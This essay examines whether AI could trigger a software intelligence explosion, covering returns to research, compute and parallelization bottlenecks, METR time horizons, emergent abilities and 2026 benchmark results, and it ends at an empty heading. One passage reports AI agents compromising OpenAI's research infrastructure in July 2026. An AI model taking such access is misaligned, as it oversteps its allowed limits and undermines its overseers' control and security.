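Whether any of this happens depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*. Nobody can observe either number directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If research effort and software have both been growing at steady rates, the extra effort must have been just enough to offset the extra difficulty, so *a*/*b* equals the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research effort. Researchers call this ratio *r*, the returns to research. A company whose software supplies its own research effort will see progress accelerate if *r* is above 1 and slow down if *r* is below 1.

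Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that *r* could well be above 1. In a follow-up for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the result. They imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thinking. Computing power stays fixed. The simulation draws its main inputs at random from these ranges:

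| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software hits its limits, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and still have to share the same computers for experiments. The starting point for *r* is a study of computer vision by the research group Epoch AI, which found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden made several adjustments to that figure and ended up at 1.2. To estimate the limits, they guess that the first fully automated researchers will need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They add a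 further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold for improvements on the brain.

In 57 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year. In 18 percent, at least ten years did. Three years separated GPT-2, which was barely coherent, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden say readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers.

The model's middle values correspond to *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.25, so *a* − *b* is 0.05, a tenth of the value in the first column of the table of doublings. Each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. The doubling time would halve only after 20 doublings, a million-fold improvement, and *r* falls in the model as software nears its limits, so progress would start slowing before long. Most of the compression therefore comes from the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half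 of AI progress, so software progress has to be six times as fast to deliver three years of overall progress in one. Their range for the immediate speed-up gives about a 60 percent chance of that, even without any later acceleration.

The immediate speed-up is also the part that depends most on opinion. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures of 10, 21 and 28, depending on how the question was asked, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements, which is Christiano's point about precursors. They reached the same broad conclusion when they modelled a gradual build-up to full automation.

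### Are the returns above one?

Several other researchers have estimated *r*, including Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for computer vision and language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these estimates and adds a new one.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
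| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies wholly above 1. Most of the central values are slightly above 1, so a small error could change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

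Tadepalli's own estimate shows where such errors come from. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, according to a weighted average of four studies. The logarithms of these rates are 0.86 and 0.92, and dividing the second by the first gives 1.07. But published estimates of the efficiency trend differ by a factor of ten. An explosion happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency trends and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

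Tadepalli adds a second condition. Besides becoming more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, AI has to take over more of the tasks that only people can do. If AI did nine tenths of a project's work instantly and people still did the rest, the project could go at most ten times faster. To estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. By that measure, automation is spreading more than fast enough, with a corresponding return of 3.45, although the range of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes 1.

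Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the simulations reflect only the spread of published evidence. They also don't account for any shortage of computing power for running experiments or training new models.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we should doubt the growth these models describe, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

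This shows that *b* is greater than zero, which nobody in the debate denies. An explosion is ruled out only if *b* is at least as large as *a*. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and over the same four decades chip density doubled about twenty times. That makes *r* roughly 5 for chips, higher than any of the central estimates for AI software. Chip progress didn't explode, because denser chips didn't produce more researchers. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip density, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

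This doesn't answer another of Thorstad's arguments. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but performance in fields such as chess and weather forecasting has improved only roughly linearly. If AI software behaves the same way, a million-fold improvement might make each system only moderately cleverer. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra effective computing power, meaning hardware multiplied by the efficiency of software, will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past. They cite Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase might bring 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Most of that gain is in numbers and speed. But thirty million such researchers would still be a formidable workforce, so Thorstad's point counts more against godlike individual machines than against very fast progress.

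*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a less careful version of the argument, presenting the rising cost of AI research as a refutation of Good and Bostrom. It argues that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should be getting cheaper, but between 2020 and 2025 laboratories' spending grew at least as fast as their models' abilities. In most of those years, though, people did nearly all the research. We should expect costs to rise before AI is improving itself, and that rise doesn't show what would happen afterwards.

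### Do experiments hold everything up?

AI research takes both ideas and computers to test them on. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits how fast research can go.

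Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that thinking and computing power are complements. Epoch concedes that there is no good estimate of σ for AI research, but says complements are common elsewhere in the economy. In American manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. If σ were the same for AI research, and thinking and computing power carried equal weight in the standard formula, an infinite supply of AI researchers would raise total research effort only about fivefold, so software progress could speed up once but couldn't keep accelerating.

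The manufacturing figure may be a poor guide to AI research. A factory worker with no machine can't do much, but a researcher who is short of computing power can think harder about which experiments to run, or try an idea on a small model first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. If the two can replace each other, companies should have started using a lot more computing power per researcher.

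They did, and from this Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, which means computing power and researchers are good substitutes. But the largest AI models also grew enormously, and researchers may learn little about GPT-4 from an experiment that was big enough to teach them something about GPT-2. A second version of the analysis therefore counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

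Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The second depends on a weak assumption. They had no figures for research computing, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but that is about nine times as much for experiments as for final training, rather than a third as much.

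The LessWrong version of Forethought's essay includes a historical argument against treating computing power and research labour as strong complements. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments varied by a factor of about 100 million, while research labour varied by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If progress had required the two in fixed proportions, one of them would have been badly short for much of that time. If computing power has outgrown labour by that much, researchers may well be the scarcer input now, in which case adding AI researchers would help a lot at first. The counterargument is that experiments have grown too, which Whitfill and Wu's second version takes into account.

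Training could be a bottleneck even if experiments aren't. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large models. In one study, algorithms for the initial stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, new algorithms would stop helping altogether until the company bought more chips for training. Automated researchers might then build up a stock of excellent ideas, a hardware overhang in reverse, and those ideas would all start to help at once when the chips arrived.

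### How many researchers can work at once?

All these models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, even if each addition helps less than the last. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and each round has to wait for the one before. AI research has the same problem, because a training run consists of computations that depend on earlier ones. A million researchers would also need some way to avoid duplicating one another's work.

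Better tools can raise this ceiling. Trammell's example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more computing power at once. If such tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases is true, so even a solid estimate that *r* is above 1 wouldn't settle whether an explosion will happen.

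AI researchers have some advantages over human researchers. New copies can start with everything the existing copies know, and they can share code and results without years of training. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Mines, factories and smarter designers

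Vinding's objection to self-improvement is broader than any of these. An AI that became brilliant at writing AI software would still depend on mines, chip factories and power stations, just as his people who wake up with an IQ of 200 would.

The growth equation above already allows for most of Vinding's point, because it holds the number of chips fixed. The software can still double ten times in 3.3 years if *a* − *b* is 0.5. Such an explosion needs no new mines, because it makes better use of existing chips. Vinding's point does limit how far the process can go and how quickly clever software could change anything outside a computer.

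Luuk's simulations illustrate the second limit. A simulated scientist tests hypotheses one at a time, and greater intelligence makes it more likely to pick a promising one but doesn't make the test faster. With perfect judgement, the scientist finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as they are in software, and in 902 when each test took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might. More intelligence couldn't have shortened either time, because the scientist was already choosing the best available hypothesis every time. AI research mostly involves fast tests, while developing drugs, materials and new chip factories involves slow ones.

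In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running it improves about tenfold a year. Together, that is enough for the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Suppose AI now contributes 1 percent as much research as people do. At those rates, it would contribute about a quarter as much after one year and six times as much after two. Total research effort would rise by about a quarter in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second, without any jump or acceleration in the growth of AI itself.

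Vinding could correctly reply that these rates depend on the industries he lists. Forethought expects the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other constraints stop further growth. Political opposition may limit growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

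Another objection is that once AI passes human level, it will have to improve itself without help from anyone smarter. Until recently, AI systems always had designers who were smarter than they were. People could see what was wrong with a weak chess program, for example, because they understood chess better than it did.

But designers often don't need to be better at a task than the system they design. The people who built AlphaZero couldn't play Go nearly as well as it does. They needed a training method and a way to tell a win from a loss. Similarly, an AI can try many changes to its successor's training and keep those that give better results. This works well for making code faster, because a computer can check the results. It works less well for qualities such as judgement about which research is worth doing, because it isn't clear how to measure success.

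### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026, AI companies were publishing measurements of the loop, and code was the easiest thing to count. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the number of lines of code its engineers merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That doesn't necessarily mean they made eight times as much progress, since AI-written code may be longer than it needs to be, and somebody still has to decide what to build.

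OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer hours than its people did. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record in August, but the company had more computing power than before, which would have raised the number anyway.

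People still provided most of the direction. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the cases. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

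Estimates of productivity are lower and less certain than the counts of code. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated their gain at 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4x, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. People are not good at judging their own productivity gains. In 2025, METR measured the work of experienced programmers directly and found that AI tools had slowed them down.

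Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to test whether the loop can sustain itself yet. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that gaining one point takes about 15 percent more software efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more research effort. So if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, it provides the extra research effort needed for the next one, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

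Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Even if research productivity rose fourfold over that period, it rose only about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. A twofold rise would mean 4 or 5 percent per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Someone who mistook the eightfold rise in code for an eightfold rise in research productivity would get about 14 percent per point and wrongly conclude that the feedback loop was close to the threshold.

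The 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. GPT-5 helped researchers much more than GPT-2 did, even after allowing for the difference in ability. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company believes it works. Judgement matters more than code, and there is some evidence that it is improving too. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

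If AI does start to accelerate its own improvement, it may not do so in every area at once. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of building a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that one free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, mostly in work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. They also think AI could become much better at research on algorithms while improving slowly at messier tasks elsewhere in the economy.

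Companies can choose to slow down between steps, which the growth equations leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it placed further restrictions on work with its newest model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59 percent, but researchers used more computing power on other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

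## Has AI progress since 2018 come in steps or leaps?

When Vinding published his critique in September 2018, a company that wanted a spam filter had to train one on thousands of emails that people had labelled as junk or genuine, and the resulting program could do nothing else. By late 2026 the same company could ask an AI agent to write, test and install a filter, then ask the same agent to tidy up its accounts. The many systems that came in between are the most direct evidence on Vinding's question about the slightly less competent test models.

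### From a filter to an agent

In October 2018 Google published BERT, a neural network that had learned general patterns of language by guessing missing words. A company building a spam filter could add one small layer to BERT and train it briefly on labelled emails, instead of training a model on English from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) wrote fluent paragraphs and could attempt tasks such as summarising without special training, though it usually did them badly. With GPT-3 (2020), a user could paste in a few labelled emails and ask for the next label. Codex (2021) wrote short programs. GPT-3.5 (2022), the basis of the first ChatGPT, followed ordinary instructions, so a user could describe what counted as spam. GPT-4 (2023) made fewer mistakes on hard questions and accepted images.

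OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) was the first prominent reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. During 2025, companies gave reasoning models tools for running code and editing files. The resulting agents could write a filter, run it, and fix it if it failed.

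Some of these steps were large. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which was more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. But OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI forecast how well it would predict text, using test models that needed at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. So test models of the kind Vinding describes existed even where the public saw a big gap between releases. But the forecast covered average error, and OpenAI could infer much less from it about which particular skills GPT-4 would have.

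### Checking the expectations of 2018

Vinding listed three things people could do and computers couldn't: have meaningful conversations, learn fast from a few examples, and experience and express feelings. He was describing 2018, not making a forecast, but he used the list to argue that computers had been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without matching people's other abilities. Within two years, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, although it retained nothing it had learned once the conversation ended. ChatGPT could hold a meaningful conversation a little over four years after he wrote. Language models now express feelings too, but whether they experience any is an open question.

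He was more accurate about how machines learn. He noted that programs like AlphaZero gained their skills through expensive trial and error with readily available feedback, and doubted that this method would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities. Language models initially avoided this problem by learning from text. Since 2024, however, much of their progress has come from trial and error, with the fastest gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

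Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of their designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but Vinding's doubt would lead us to expect trouble with such work.

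Vinding was less accurate in expecting developers to direct a machine's abilities toward useful ends gradually, as the machine acquired them. He criticised Gloor for imagining a lot of competence that nobody knew how to direct, but GPT-3 was a mild case of this. It had a wide range of skills in 2020, but it often continued a user's question with more questions instead of answering. OpenAI didn't release versions that reliably followed instructions until early 2022, a delay that did little harm because GPT-3 was weak.

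One network improved at law, medicine, programming and poetry together. Vinding had expected machines to overtake people at one task after another, and he warned against imagining future software as a single mind. The outcome is closer to what Gloor expected when he suggested that many skills share an underlying cause.

Some people who expected a jump predicted a "brain in a box" scenario, which AI has not followed so far. General systems arrived while they were still bad at nearly everything, and companies sold them to the public for years as they improved. Gloor's fastest scenario, in which AI goes from below human intelligence to far above it in well under a year, hasn't happened either. Yudkowsky's position is harder to judge because he allowed for impressive systems before the decisive one. Evidence from language models can't refute Byrnes, who expects the jump to come from a different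 kind of AI.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published what looked like good evidence for leaps, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their dozens of examples, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every two- and three-digit arithmetic problem wrong, and accuracy began to climb steeply only at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities appeared the same way, tests on weaker models might give no warning.

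A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the leaps came from how researchers had scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

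Giving credit only for exact answers can make steady progress look like a leap. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit sum rises from 50 to 90 percent, the share of sums it gets entirely right rises from 3 to 59 percent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly right answers, scores rose smoothly with model size. Using larger tests, they also found that small models did slightly better than chance on problems they had seemed unable to do. They even made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsh metric.

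They added that language models might still have emergent abilities, and later work gives some reason to think so. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even under smoother metrics, performance on some tests stayed at chance level until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain point. So the choice of metric explains many of the leaps in the 2022 collection, but perhaps not all.

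### A job with fifty steps

The same arithmetic applies to agents, as the earlier example of a 100-step job showed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the agent is equally reliable at each step.

| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to half |
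|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 77.8% | 138 |

When an agent's reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, its success rate on the whole job rises from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. Suppose checking the agent's work costs a tenth as much as doing the job by hand, and a person redoes every job the agent gets wrong. At 90 percent reliability per step, using the agent costs about 9 percent more than doing without it, while at 99 percent it cuts the total cost in half. The agent starts to save money at about 95.5 percent, so a small improvement in reliability per step could take companies from ignoring it to installing it everywhere.

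The same applies to harmful tasks. If an attack on a computer network takes 50 steps, defenders would see almost no successful attacks by the first agent and a great many by the second. Reliability on single steps improves smoothly, so people who track it could predict the change, but others would get no warning.

In the last column of the table, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the jobs it can do. If developers cut the error rate by the same percentage every month, job length grows exponentially.

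Real tasks differ in more than their number of steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks had differed only in their number of steps, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Some tasks evidently contain a step that a given model can't do.

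### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures task length by paying skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. When the agent succeeds, it is often several times faster than the person.

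The table gives METR's estimates for a series of leading models. The estimates come from different versions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4.5-fold |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 4-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 8-fold |
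| o1-preview | September 2024 | about 20 minutes | 4-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | 2.5-fold |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours | 2-fold |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.2-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.4-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | 3-fold |

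GPT-4 made the biggest gain, raising the horizon from 36 seconds to 5 minutes in 12 months. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the horizon had doubled about every nine months. At that rate the gain would have taken 27 months, so GPT-4 was about 15 months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts ignored historical jumps that were less than ten years ahead of trend. By that standard GPT-4 was an ordinary step, though partly because the trend was already so steep.

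Estimates for a single model can be very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. The range is wide because the test set has few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. Opus 4.5 came out ten weeks earlier. Measured from there, the central estimate puts Opus 4.6 about six months ahead of the long-run trend of a doubling every seven months. The low end puts it two months behind the trend, and the high end two years ahead. We can't tell from METR's data which of these is right.

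The trend over many models is more reliable, and it has become steeper. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated the first three rates in the table below in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Faisal (2026) gives the most recent rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, based on METR's November update.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
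|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Update of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

Vinding expected the growth rate of computing to keep declining slightly, but by this measure of what computers can do, the pace has nearly doubled.

Greenblatt had seriously considered that progress might be more abrupt. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and he thought this might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but it reached a little over two. He concluded that progress had been about 50 percent faster than before, without any very large jumps. The horizon passed eight hours about six months later than in his scenario.

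*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests whether the acceleration could come from the way METR measures. It redoes the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could still bias the trend.

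Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed the easy range between 2023 and late 2024. If their underlying ability had been growing steadily, their horizons should have grown more slowly after that. They grew faster, which makes a real acceleration more likely.

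However, measurement is getting harder. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, but the set still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long many of them would take a person. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is therefore a rougher estimate than GPT-5's two hours.

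### Does the trend hold for real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI observed internally and 41 times what Google did.

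A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work followed the same trend with a constant gap, it would be only about 18 months behind at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, and a company may give its agents harder work as they improve, which would hold the figure down. But if he is right, progress on ordinary work has been even more gradual than METR's chart suggests.

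### Epoch's index and the break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and covers more than software. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

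Those figures imply a gain of nearly 18 points a year between the first two models and about 19 points a year since. At that pace, Fable 5.2's five-point lead equals about three months of progress. Bogaart and her colleagues say that the model is above the trend reasoning models had been following before Astra, but that it is just one data point. The top models are also close in capability, and they put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72 percent.

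The index does show an earlier break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve using only the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On three of the measures (the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

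This is probably the clearest discontinuity since 2018, and it came from a change in method, as people who expect jumps would predict. But it was fairly small, since o1-preview's horizon was only about 20 minutes. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers were trying to improve, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

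There may have been a second break in the trend, at Anthropic. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people credit this to AI's help with AI research, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds the evidence for such help convincing. But nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. That would mean the same change reached the two companies at different times, not that the industry as a whole sped up twice.

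dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another pseudonymous writer, replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models and got a good fit from a jump at Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. With so few models on the chart, a jump and a gradual acceleration look much alike, and it may take another year of releases to separate them.

### Two scores that rose very fast

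ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like puzzles whose rules an AI has to work out by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. Those two results alone would suggest a leap.

In those eight months OpenAI and Anthropic released several intermediate models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and no company went straight from the models of March to Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also had a close rival in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 percent on the same setup in the same month. The scoring makes early progress hard to see because it penalises an AI for using more actions than people do, so a model that solved puzzles after many unnecessary actions would get little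 credit.

The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, shows the steps in such a climb more clearly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. Grok 4 reached about 16 percent that July, Gemini 3 Pro 31 percent in November and GPT-5.2 just over 50 percent in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. Any of these scores might have looked like a leap to someone who had missed the one before. Still, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to a high level in about half the time, so there was less time to notice the progress.

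GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize ran it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points higher than with the standard setup. The gain came from a change in the software around the model. Gradualists have to worry about this sort of threshold effect, because anyone who tested the model only on the standard setup would have underestimated it. Safety testers can also underestimate a model if users later find a better way to run it.

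The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid for, and their score is the share of projects where the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, and that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both already available, scored about 21 percent.

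The size of the last step depends on how we measure it. Fable 5.2 accounts for just over half of the total rise in percentage points. But a score can't go above 100 percent, so people often compare odds, meaning successes per failure. The odds rose about tenfold between the first agent and the 21 percent models, then another 2.6-fold with Fable 5.2. On a logarithmic scale of odds, Fable 5.2 accounts for about 30 percent of the total rise.

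*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps, so we can't really say whether a model was a big leap or a small increment. Lewis is right about the measures, but we can still ask what share of paid projects a model can do, and a client would certainly notice when that share doubled from one in five to two in five. DeepMind's safety plan could tolerate a step of that size, because it assumes only that models don't go straight from failing at a task to doing it reliably, and Fable 5.2 still fails at most of these projects.

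### Why most forecasts were too low

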